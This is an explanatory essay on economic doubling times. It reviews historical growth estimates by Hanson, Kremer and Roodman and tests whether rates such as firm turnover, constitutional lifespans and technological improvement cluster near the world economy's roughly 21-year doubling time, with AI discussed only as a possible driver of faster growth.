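# Economic doubling times, and whether the rest of society speeds up when the economy does

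## What is a doubling time, and what does it mean for other rates to keep pace with it?

The doubling time of an economy is the time its output takes to double. World output took about a thousand years to double in the farming era, and now takes roughly fifteen to twenty-five. Economists more often quote growth as a percentage per year, but a doubling time is easier to compare with other durations, such as the life of a company or the length of a business cycle. The economist Robin Hanson is the main source of the idea that many of these durations change with the economy's doubling time, so that a much faster economy would probably speed up the rest of society.

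Forecasts about artificial intelligence have made people interested in this idea now. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to work out how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it doubled every year, a bill that took two years to draft and pass would come into force in an economy about four times as large as the one its drafters had studied. Would legislatures speed up to match? Would firms come and go many times faster than they do now, and would customs about work or marriage shift within months?

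Binder's figure is for physical output rather than GDP, because prices in such an economy would change too much for converting it to GDP to be meaningful. It is therefore only loosely comparable to the doubling time of today's world GDP.

### From a growth rate to a doubling time

An economy that grows by a fraction g every year is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time T:

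T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) = 0.693 / ln(1 + g)

This holds for growth that compounds once a year, which is how official figures normally present it. Theorists often prefer growth that compounds continuously at a rate r, so that the economy is e^(rt) times its starting size after t years. The formula then becomes simpler:

T = 0.693 / r

The two rates convert by r = ln(1 + g). At low growth the difference hardly matters. At high growth it does.

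| Growth rate per year | Doubling time, yearly compounding | Doubling time, continuous compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.1 years |
| 4.7% | 15.1 years | 14.7 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |

Three percent is close to the world economy's current growth rate. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If they lasted, those rates would double output in 22.7 and 20.1 years. The middle row matches the industrial era's fifteen-year doubling time in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson (1998) obtained by fitting a sum of exponential curves to estimates of world output. Tom Davidson, writing in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called a rate of thirty percent explosive growth. *The economic alignment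 problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the same figure in its scenario of an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid AI progress.

Davidson describes 30 percent annual growth as ten times faster than the recent 3 percent. The percentage is ten times larger, but with yearly compounding the doubling time falls from 23.4 years to 2.6, a factor of about nine. Cutting it tenfold would take 34 percent growth. The starting point makes a bigger difference. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* starts from a historical trend of 2.07 percent, a doubling time of 34 years, so reaching 30 percent would be nearly a thirteenfold speed-up. From Hanson's doubling time of fifteen years, it would be less than sixfold. People who ask whether society could run "ten times faster" are therefore assuming a baseline, usually without stating it.

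Accelerating growth has no single doubling time, but we can still measure how long each doubling takes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quote a definition based on this from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls AI takeoff "slow" if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. They also give a toy case in which the stock of automated factories grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, so its doubling time is 2 × 0.693 / ln 1.75, or about two and a half years.

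### Speeds of different kinds

The number of journals grows, firms disappear, booms turn into slumps, and a new machine may take decades to reach most households. Each of these processes has a different kind of speed.

Doubling time is the obvious measure of growth, but a population can replace all its members without growing. The speed of replacement can be measured by the half-life, the time it takes for half of a starting group to disappear. In the simplest model, members drop out at a constant rate λ, whatever their age. The fraction of the group left after t years is then e^(−λt), and the half-life is 0.693/λ years. The same formula gives the doubling time for continuous growth at rate λ. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) found in *The mortality of companies* that this model describes listed companies rather well. Among more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between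 1950 and 2009, the chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on a company's age, and the half-life was about ten years, equivalent to a turnover of 6.7 percent a year.

The only thing to measure in a cycle is its period, the time from one peak to the next. A delay runs from a cause to a response, so its length depends on what counts as the response. Davidson dates the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950. The adoption lag is seventy years if measured to the end of that process, and much shorter if measured to the point when half of all homes had power.

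Each of these figures is a characteristic time, a number of years that describes how fast a process runs. The shared unit is convenient but can mislead, because one can divide a doubling time by a half-life, or a half-life by the period of a cycle, and mistake the result for a fact of nature when it depends partly on how each time is defined.

The half-life of companies shows how such figures can mislead. If the half-life is ten years and the yearly risk of death, λ, is constant, the average lifespan is 14.4 years, because the average is 1/λ and the half-life is 0.693/λ. The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Daepp and colleagues got half-lives from 7.0 to 11.9 years, and the lowest came from leaving out companies that outlived the data. Their dataset counts a company as born in the first year it reports sales in the database, not when it was founded, and as dead when it stops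 reporting them. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 percent. The ten-year half-life is therefore a good measure of how long companies stay separately listed, but a poor measure of how long businesses survive.

A statement like "firms turn over about as fast as the economy grows" therefore depends partly on how the two rates are measured and defined. Tracking a single ratio over time is more trustworthy, provided the measure and definition stay the same. The factor of 1.44 between average lifespan and half-life, for example, then cancels out, as long as the yearly risk doesn't depend on age.

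### Keeping pace

The relative rate of a process is its speed divided by the speed of economic growth. To find it, divide the economy's doubling time by the characteristic time of the process. Take firms with a half-life of ten years in an economy that doubles in twenty:

relative rate = 20 / 10 = 2

Now suppose the economy speeds up tenfold, so that it doubles in two years. If the half-life of firms falls to one year, half of all firms would vanish every year instead of one in fifteen, but the relative rate would still be 2 / 1 = 2, so firm turnover would have kept pace with growth. If the half-life stays at ten years, the relative rate drops to 0.2. In the time it takes half the firms to disappear, the economy would grow 32-fold, compared with 41 percent before. With a half-life of five years, firms would turn over twice as fast as before but still fall behind growth, with a relative rate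 of 0.4.

Keeping pace means that the ratio stays constant, even if it is far from 1. A five-year business cycle in the twenty-year economy has a relative rate of 4, and after the speed-up it would keep pace by shrinking to six months. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay from the blog Sideways View, expresses this by measuring time in economic doublings instead of calendar years. By that measure, the cycle takes a quarter of a doubling both before and after the speed-up.

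A speed-up is proportional when all rates rise by the same factor, and uneven when some rise much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difference by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If every process sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course, only faster. They think this is unlikely because people's thinking and learning are hard to speed up and many institutions run on fixed schedules. To picture the uneven case, they imagine technology developing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

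You can't tell from an overall growth figure which kind of speed-up has taken place. Open Philanthropy's definition of explosive growth requires only that the total grow ten times faster, and Davidson allows that fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does today while other fields made up the difference. Hanson's 2026 essay *AI is Acceleration* gives a historical example. Over the last thousand years, people have greatly raised the rate at which they can increase wealth, but have not raised by much the rate at which they can increase the human population. Population growth has become much slower relative to wealth growth, so wealth per person has risen.

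### Three claims that are easy to run together

The clustering claim is that many social and economic characteristic times are currently close to the economy's doubling time. A second claim, about history, is that other rates rose along with growth as the doubling time fell from centuries to decades. A third claim is a forecast that they would rise together again if AI made the economy grow much faster. Each claim can be true without the others.

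Scientific journals are a good test because they fit the clustering claim but not the historical one. Hanson cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who reported in 1963 that the number of journals had doubled about every fifteen years since roughly 1750. In 1750 world output took around a century to double, so the relative rate of journals was close to 7. By the twentieth century it was about 1, on Hanson's fifteen-year figure for the economy. The relative rate fell because the economy sped up while journals kept growing at the same pace. Even in a careful survey of present-day rates, journals would look like evidence of clustering, and this history would be missing.

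A custom can also keep pace with the economy perfectly and still fall outside any cluster around the doubling time. If it took a hundred years to change when the economy doubled in a thousand, and takes two years now that the economy doubles in twenty, its relative rate has been 10 throughout.

A process's past record also doesn't settle whether it will keep pace with the economy in the future. The half-life of firms might have shortened in step with the economy for two centuries, then stop shortening once it reaches the time a new manager needs to learn the job. A process that has run at the same speed since before the steam engine, because every step waited on a human decision, might speed up abruptly once machines make the decisions.

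The stable-ratio default is to expect, when little else is known, that relative rates will stay as they are unless there is a specific reason for one of them to change. In *this time is always different*, Hanson similarly asks opponents of new technology for concrete reasons to think a change is unusually bad before they resist it. Clustering alone is weak support for the default, since rates can be close together for unrelated reasons, as with the journals. Stronger support would come from evidence that the same ratios survived earlier speed-ups, or from a mechanism that ties a given rate to growth and would still operate at the higher speed.

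## How fast has the world economy doubled, from foraging to the present?

The world economy has sped up enormously at least twice, with the adoption of farming and with the industrial revolution. To judge whether the rest of society kept pace, we need to know how fast output doubled before and after each change. Nobody measured world output at the time, so the early figures are reconstructions, and most start from rough guesses about the population.

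### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's 1998 paper on exponential modes covers two million years. Most of its data come from the economist Brad De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of output per person. The historian Angus Maddison had already estimated output per person for 1820 onwards. For earlier dates, De Long relied on a pattern in Maddison's figures. Until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per person. If poor people raise more surviving children when they have more to live on, one can infer incomes from population growth.

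De Long also adjusted for new goods. He estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by another factor of four. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it.

Hanson used the adjusted series but replaced its three oldest population figures with two newer ones: about ten thousand people two million years ago, inferred from genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points. He first fitted them with a sum of exponentials:

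Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + c₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each T is a doubling time and each c sets the size of its term. Every term grows at a constant rate, but the total speeds up whenever a faster term overtakes a slower one. Hanson calls each term a growth mode.

The fit was close, but one of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a second formula, the constant-elasticity combination, which joins an old mode x to a new mode y like this:

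C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger value makes the switch more sudden, and a value close to zero spreads it over a very long time. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology raised harvests.

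| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, constant elasticity | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 under farming and every 15 under industry. In the second fit, the industrial economy would double every 6.3 years once the transition was over. Hanson's explanation for the slower growth of his own day was that the world was still in the middle of that transition.

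Hanson preferred the constant-elasticity model, but growth since 2000 counts against it. When two modes are equal in size, the model's formula sets the growth rate of the whole economy at the average of their two rates. In 2020 that would have meant a doubling time of about 12.5 years, and a shorter one each year after. World output takes more than twenty years to double.

Hanson also tries to explain why growth comes in modes. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, then slow as its size limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that the whole economy starts to grow at its rate. He thinks such a process may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can start, which would explain why nobody industrialized in 5000 BC.

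### Extrapolating to another mode

If there have been several jumps in growth, there might be another. Hanson assumed that the next jump would shorten the doubling time by about the same factor as one of the earlier jumps had. The constant-elasticity model then gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, and the sum of exponentials gave a range from about three weeks to four years. He estimated the date of the jump in a similar way, from how much the economy grew under each earlier mode. Several of his sample dates fell between 2030 and 2075, though some had already passed when he wrote.

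Only two of the three figures in weeks come from transitions in actual output, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The third compares foraging with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years. Hanson included brains as the growth mode before human economies, but conceded that brain size does not translate directly into output. His forecasts also changed as he revised the work. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision puts it at weeks, and the abstract of a later version puts it at days.

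He acknowledged that growth might be close to a physical limit and that it was hard to see in any detail how an economy could double in two weeks. He called the results "fantastic", but noted that an equally accurate forecast would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or industry. The later abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output in his series grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold and the constant-elasticity model 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. The test provides some evidence about growth within a mode that had already begun, but little about whether another will follow.

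### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration, and *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the classic argument for this view. A larger population produces more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, so technology should advance faster when there are more people. For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than richer people.

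A simple version shows how the two assumptions work together. Let output be A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level m, then

A·P^(α−1) = m, so P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If technology in turn grows at a rate gP, in proportion to the number of people, then

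growth rate of P = gP/(1−α)

Kremer found that population history fits a pattern in which a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. He also found that, among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a more general form of the equation to world output Y:

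dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

The growth rate is s·Y^B. When B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. When B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The solution, starting from output Y₀, is

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = Y₀^(−B)/(sB), when output becomes infinite. This happens because each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. If B is 1 and one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

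Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves of this kind. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the path of output from then on, and fitted the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. In the fitted model, the median date for output to become infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

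Roodman does not expect infinite output, though his equations produce it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he points out that the equations assume innovations spread instantly, when in reality they take time. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the infinite result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another surge.

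His result raises doubts about whether steady growth is normal. Doubling all the workers, machines and skills in an economy should double its output. Doubling its technology as well should quadruple output, leaving four times as much to reinvest. Standard textbook models avoid the resulting acceleration only by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next figure fell among thousands of simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was therefore a sharper break than the model's smooth acceleration would predict, which is some evidence for Hanson's modes. Since 1990, output has been unusually low relative to the simulations.

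### How much of the early record is guesswork

Both accounts depend on numbers that may be badly wrong. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little support for the view that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Newer data could also change a key parameter in Kremer's model enough to remove the acceleration, and the history of agriculture suggested to Garfinkel that the model overstates the role of innovation in early growth.

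Raising a single population estimate by 50 percent can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. In Kremer's series, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after. If there were actually 255 million people in AD 1, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years. One database that Roodman used puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at plus or minus 75 percent.

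Published estimates tend to agree, but scholars have copied and adjusted each other's numbers for decades. De Long wrote that the close match between his sources shows "just that they are the same". The output figures add little independent evidence, because De Long derived early incomes from population growth. In Maddison's later estimates, income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, while De Long's method gave a rise of about a fifth.

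The estimate for the foraging era is weaker still. Going from ten thousand people two million years ago to four million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or about 230,000 years each, so Hanson's figure is close to what these two points alone would give. Roodman notes that the first point describes only the breeding population from which modern humans descend. He also found an apparent arithmetic error behind the estimate of half a million people at a date between the two, because the density and land area in its source multiply to almost ten million. An earlier version of Hanson's table, in the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, gives a doubling time of 130,000 years for foraging but almost the same farming figure as the later version.

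Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In a detailed reply, a commenter on his essay accepts that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to settle much, but objects that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters and fits the centuries after 1500 badly. De Long's figures support the objection about poor fit. The table gives the doubling times implied by his two series.

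| Period | With new-goods adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 970 years | 970 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 900 years | 900 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 221 years | 221 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 67 years | 101 years |
| 1850 to 1900 | 31 years | 45 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 26 years | 36 years |
| 1950 to 1960 | 13 years | 15 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 12 years | 14 years |
| 1970 to 1980 | 16 years | 19 years |
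| 1980 to 1990 | 18 years | 22 years |
| 1990 to 2000 | 17 years | 21 years |

The growth rate rose over more than four centuries, with no single date at which one steady rate replaced another, so Hanson needed either the 58-year mode or a very slow transition. The disputed shape of the curve matters a great deal for forecasting, because it determines whether to expect another acceleration and how sudden it would be, but much less for comparing the farming economy with the modern one. Even if the farming-era doubling time were 500 years or 2,000, modern output would still grow at least twenty times faster.

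### The slowdown since the 1960s

Doubling times stopped shrinking in the 1960s. Without the new-goods adjustment, world output grew fast enough in that decade to double in 14 years, but by the 1980s doubling would have taken 22 years. According to Roodman, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, faster than in the 1980s but much more slowly than in the 1960s.

Slower population growth is part of the cause. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's feedback loop depends on extra output leading to more people, who then have more ideas, but in most of the world richer families now have fewer children. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the accelerating equation to population alone and, evidently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. On that date, world population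 was growing at about half its peak rate.

Output has fallen behind the accelerating curve too. The smooth version of Roodman's fit puts world output in 2026 about two-thirds above its 2019 level. The yearly growth rates in the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* add up to about 19 percent over those seven years, at market exchange rates. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, but output grew by 6.5 percent in 2021 after falling by 3 percent in 2020. In January 2026, the World Bank said the 2020s were on course to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, according to Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*.

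Some economists doubt that even steady exponential growth is the norm. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this in the United States. If they are right, each doubling of productivity takes twice as long as the one before, unless the yearly increment rises. Philippon finds that it rose in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Output also depends on the amount of labor and capital, so this result does not give a doubling time for the world economy, but it is compatible with both a long slowdown and occasional jumps in growth.

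Sixty years is short compared with the farming era, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The slowdown is still strong evidence against the simplest version of smooth acceleration, because growth fell short of that pattern in the years with the best data.

### The doubling time today

The measured doubling time depends on how countries' outputs are added together. At market exchange rates, a haircut in Delhi counts for less than the same haircut in Chicago because it costs fewer dollars. Purchasing-power parity values both at similar prices, so it gives more weight to poorer countries (World Bank 2026, June forecast tables), many of which have been growing faster than rich ones.

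| Source and weighting | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth in 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, purchasing-power parity | 3.5% | 20.1 years | 3.1% | 22.7 years |
| IMF, market exchange rates | 2.9% | 24.2 years | 2.6% | 27.0 years |
| World Bank, market exchange rates | 2.9% | 24.2 years | 2.5% | 28.1 years |

The first row uses the IMF's October 2026 forecast. The market-rate figures come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*, which had the same 3.1 percent for 2026. The World Bank's figures are from June, as reported in Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026).

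A doubling time based on a single year's growth can mislead. The World Bank warned that growth in 2026 could fall to 1.3 percent if the year's energy shock spread to financial markets, and at that rate output would take 54 years to double. Average growth over 2025 and 2026 gives a doubling time of about 21 years at purchasing-power parity and 26 at market exchange rates. The 21-year figure is better for comparison with Hanson's, because the De Long data he used are also at purchasing-power parity.

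The world economy now grows about 3.3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 21 years. De Long's adjusted series grew faster between 1950 and 2000, at 4.7 percent a year, and doubled every 15.0 years. Without his adjustment for new goods, growth over the same period was 4.0 percent a year and the doubling time was 17.7 years. Roughly half the gap between 4.7 and 3.3 percent therefore comes from the adjustment, since official statistics count new products differently. The other half is a real slowdown from a period that included the 1950s and 1960s. If De Long's adjustment is right and new goods still add as much to growth as they did then, today's doubling time is about 18 years. Roodman left the adjustment out because the quality and variety of goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody has measured.

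The world figure also averages very different economies. The IMF's October forecast for 2026, as reported by Hou Xintong for the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), is 7.0 percent growth for India and 2.3 percent for the United States. At those rates, output would double in about 10 years in India and about 30 in the United States. The choice of economy therefore affects every comparison with another process. For example, the relative rate of turnover among listed North American companies is about 3 against American output and about 2 against world output.

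## Which other rates of change lie near the economy's doubling time today?

World output doubles about every 21 years. Here, a process counts as close to the economy's pace if its characteristic time is within a factor of three of 21 years, between 7 and 63 years. That range is wide, since its top is nine times its bottom, but a much narrower one would make little sense because switching from a half-life to an average lifespan can change a figure by a factor of 1.44.

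### Papers, companies and constitutions

The running total of scientific publications doubled every 14.0 years after 1952, according to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020). This estimate comes from exponential curves fitted to combined counts from four databases, one of which reaches back to the seventeenth century. Over the whole period, the total doubled every 17.3 years. In the postwar decades, it doubled every 12.9 years in the physical and technical sciences and every 14.8 years in the life sciences.

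A running total differs from GDP, which counts a single year's output. This doesn't matter while growth is steady, because the total and the yearly additions double together. When growth slows, the total's growth rate takes a while to fall. The estimate also depends on the database. Two of the same researchers had earlier found growth of 2.96 percent a year between 1980 and 2012 in the Web of Science, a more selective database, and at that rate publications double in 24 years. Any figure from 14 to 24 years is defensible, and all of them are close to the economy's 21.

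Bornmann and colleagues also compared the growth of British science with that of the British economy. They found that publications doubled every 14.6 years and GDP every 23.5 years, but they did not adjust GDP for inflation. Real GDP must have taken even longer to double, so the actual gap was wider.

Most of the growth in publications seems to come from having more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers in which output per person, after adjusting for co-authors, had not risen in a century. The doubling time of publications therefore describes how fast science grows in size, and has little to do with how long a discovery takes.

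The ten-year half-life that Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies also roughly fits the largest American firms. According to The Economist's *Is the Pace of Business Really Getting Quicker?* (2015), about one in twenty drops out of the S&P 500 share index each year, which implies a half-life in the index of 13.5 years. About half of those exits are takeovers.

Constitutions don't last much longer than companies. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) catalogued 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. They count a constitution as ended when a country suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment rules. They estimate that half end within 18 years and that 19 percent last at least 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

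They also give an average lifespan of 17 years, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates. If half of all constitutions last more than 18 years and a fifth last more than 50, the average should be above 20, so the median is the safer figure to use.

The 18-year figure measures how often countries adopt a new constitution, which is only a rough guide to how often they change the way they are governed. A new constitution may change little, as in the Dominican Republic, which has had 29 since 1844, the most of any country, and whose government Elkins and colleagues describe as authoritarian throughout. South Korea, on the other hand, has rewritten its constitution from top to bottom by amendment, which they count as the same constitution surviving.

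### Technologies, buildings and words

Most technologies improve faster than the economy grows. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated rates of improvement for 1,757 technologies, which together account for 97 percent of the US patents they studied from 1976 to 2015. Few of these technologies have good performance records, so the researchers inferred most of the rates from patent citations. Among 30 technologies with good records, they found that improvement was faster where the patents lay on more of the citation paths linking earlier inventions to later ones. They used this relationship to estimate the rates for the rest.

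The technologies improve by an average of 19 percent a year, but a few very fast software fields raise that average. More than 60 percent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to all the rates has its midpoint at about 12 percent. A typical technology therefore takes about six years to double its performance. Oil and gas drilling takes about 11 years, and mechanical skin treatment, the slowest, takes about 36.

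Much of business moves faster still. According to The Economist, big listed American firms held 29 days of inventory in 2014, and investors kept S&P 500 shares for an average of 200 days. The median private-sector worker had been in the same job for 4.1 years. Retiring chief executives of S&P 500 firms had served for ten years, and newly issued corporate bonds ran for an average of 17 years. Clothing traditionally has two big seasons a year, but chains such as Zara, which sends new stock to its shops twice a week, have helped to change that.

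The statisticians who compile the US national accounts assume that an office building loses about 2.5 percent of its value a year and general industrial machinery about 11 percent. At those rates, the building loses half its value in about 28 years and the machinery in about 6.

Words and simple tools change far more slowly. In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86 percent of a list of a hundred basic words, such as "water" and "hand", over a thousand years. That gives a half-life of about 4,600 years. Later linguists found that the rate differs a good deal between languages, but not enough to bring the half-life close to 21 years.

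In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) collected archaeologists' measurements of spear points, pots, clay pipes and longhouses. Extending his fitted trend gives about 5,600 years for such objects to double or halve in size, though this figure depends heavily on the time span over which the change is measured.

| Process | What the time refers to | Time | Relative rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
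| Inventory of big US firms | Average stock held | 29 days | 260 | The Economist |
| Clothing seasons | Traditional period | 6 months | 42 | The Economist |
| S&P 500 shares | Average holding time | 200 days | 38 | The Economist |
| US private-sector jobs | Median time in job so far | 4.1 years | 5.1 | The Economist |
| Typical technology | Doubling of performance | 6 years | 3.5 | Singh and colleagues |
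| Industrial machinery | Half-life of value | 6 years | 3.5 | US national accounts |
| S&P 500 chief executives | Average time served at retirement | 10 years | 2.1 | The Economist |
| Listed companies | Half-life | 10.5 years | 2.0 | Daepp and colleagues |
| Scientific publications | Doubling of running total since 1952 | 14 years | 1.5 | Bornmann and colleagues |
| New corporate bonds | Average time to repayment | 17 years | 1.2 | The Economist |
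| National constitutions | Median lifespan | 18 years | 1.2 | Elkins and colleagues |
| Office buildings | Half-life of value | 28 years | 0.75 | US national accounts |
| Basic vocabulary | Half-life | 4,600 years | 0.005 | Swadesh |
| Size of tools, pots and houses | Doubling or halving | 5,600 years | 0.004 | Perreault |

The relative rates assume that the economy doubles every 21 years. The S&P 500's turnover is left out because including it would count many of the same companies twice.

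### Do these times cluster?

Six of the fourteen times (43 percent) lie between 7 and 63 years. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many would fall in that range if the economy had no effect on them.

A logarithmic scale is the natural one for this, because it gives the step from one year to ten the same width as the step from a hundred years to a thousand. The longest time in the table is about 70,000 times the shortest. The range from 7 to 63 years spans a factor of nine. If the times were scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale, the expected share inside the range would be

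log 9 / log 70,000 = 0.20

That is about three out of fourteen. The actual number is six, and if the times were independent, six or more would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. So the times appear to cluster somewhat.

But the calculation depends on how wide a range the table covers. If we add daily news, the range widens, the expected share drops to 15 percent, and the same six processes look more remarkable. Adding app downloads from Apple, which The Economist reports happen every millisecond, would lower the expected share to 7 percent. Adding extreme cases can make the cluster look as impressive as we like, without any change in the six processes themselves.

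The cluster is also centered on a time slightly shorter than the economy's doubling time. Five of the six times are shorter than 21 years. The ninefold range includes the most processes, nine of the fourteen, when it is centered on roughly ten years. The clustering claim looked better with Hanson's older doubling time of fifteen years than it does with today's slower growth, because the range then ran from 5 to 45 years and included eight processes.

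Whether a figure falls inside the range also depends on how it is defined. The 4.1 years for American jobs includes only the time workers have spent in their current jobs so far. If they are on average about halfway through, a whole job lasts around eight years, which would be inside the range.

The 1,757 technologies allow a fairer test, because Singh and colleagues tried to cover nearly everything patented instead of picking examples. Judging by their counts and their fitted curve, 40 to 50 percent of the technologies have doubling times within the range. The doubling times do cluster, but around six years. Some of this clustering comes from the method, because regression estimates capture only the variation that patent citations can predict, and so vary less than the true rates do.

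### What gets left out

Most good social statistics go back about sixty years, roughly the length of the period Daepp and colleagues studied, 1950 to 2009. Singh and colleagues had forty years of patents. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered cost and production data on 62 technologies, accepting only unbroken yearly records at least ten years long. The longest covered 39 years.

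Records like these are biased toward processes that take years or decades, because yearly data average out anything that lasts only a week, and a process that takes a thousand years changes so slowly that it looks constant.

This alone could produce much of the apparent cluster. Imagine that social processes really are scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale, but that researchers can measure only those taking between one year and sixty. The share of their measurements falling between 7 and 60 years would be

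log(60/7) / log 60 = 0.52

Nine of the fourteen times in the table lie between one year and sixty years. Six of those nine fall in the range, and chance would put nearly five there. Once we allow for the length of the records, hardly any clustering remains to be explained.

The length of a human life probably has a similar effect on what people choose to study. A political scientist can watch several constitutions rise and fall within a career, and a retired manager can remember which competitors disappeared, but no one lives long enough to see a basic word replaced over four thousand years. People do notice very fast processes, such as a shop selling its stock every month, but they are less likely to think of them as social change.

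Some processes can't be compared with the economy's doubling time because they have no characteristic time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the prices of coal, nuclear power and solar panels. Coal prices, adjusted for inflation, have moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, so their price halved about every five years. A table of doubling and halving times would therefore include solar panels but omit coal, although a technology whose price has shown no trend for 150 years is surely relevant to whether everything moves with the economy.

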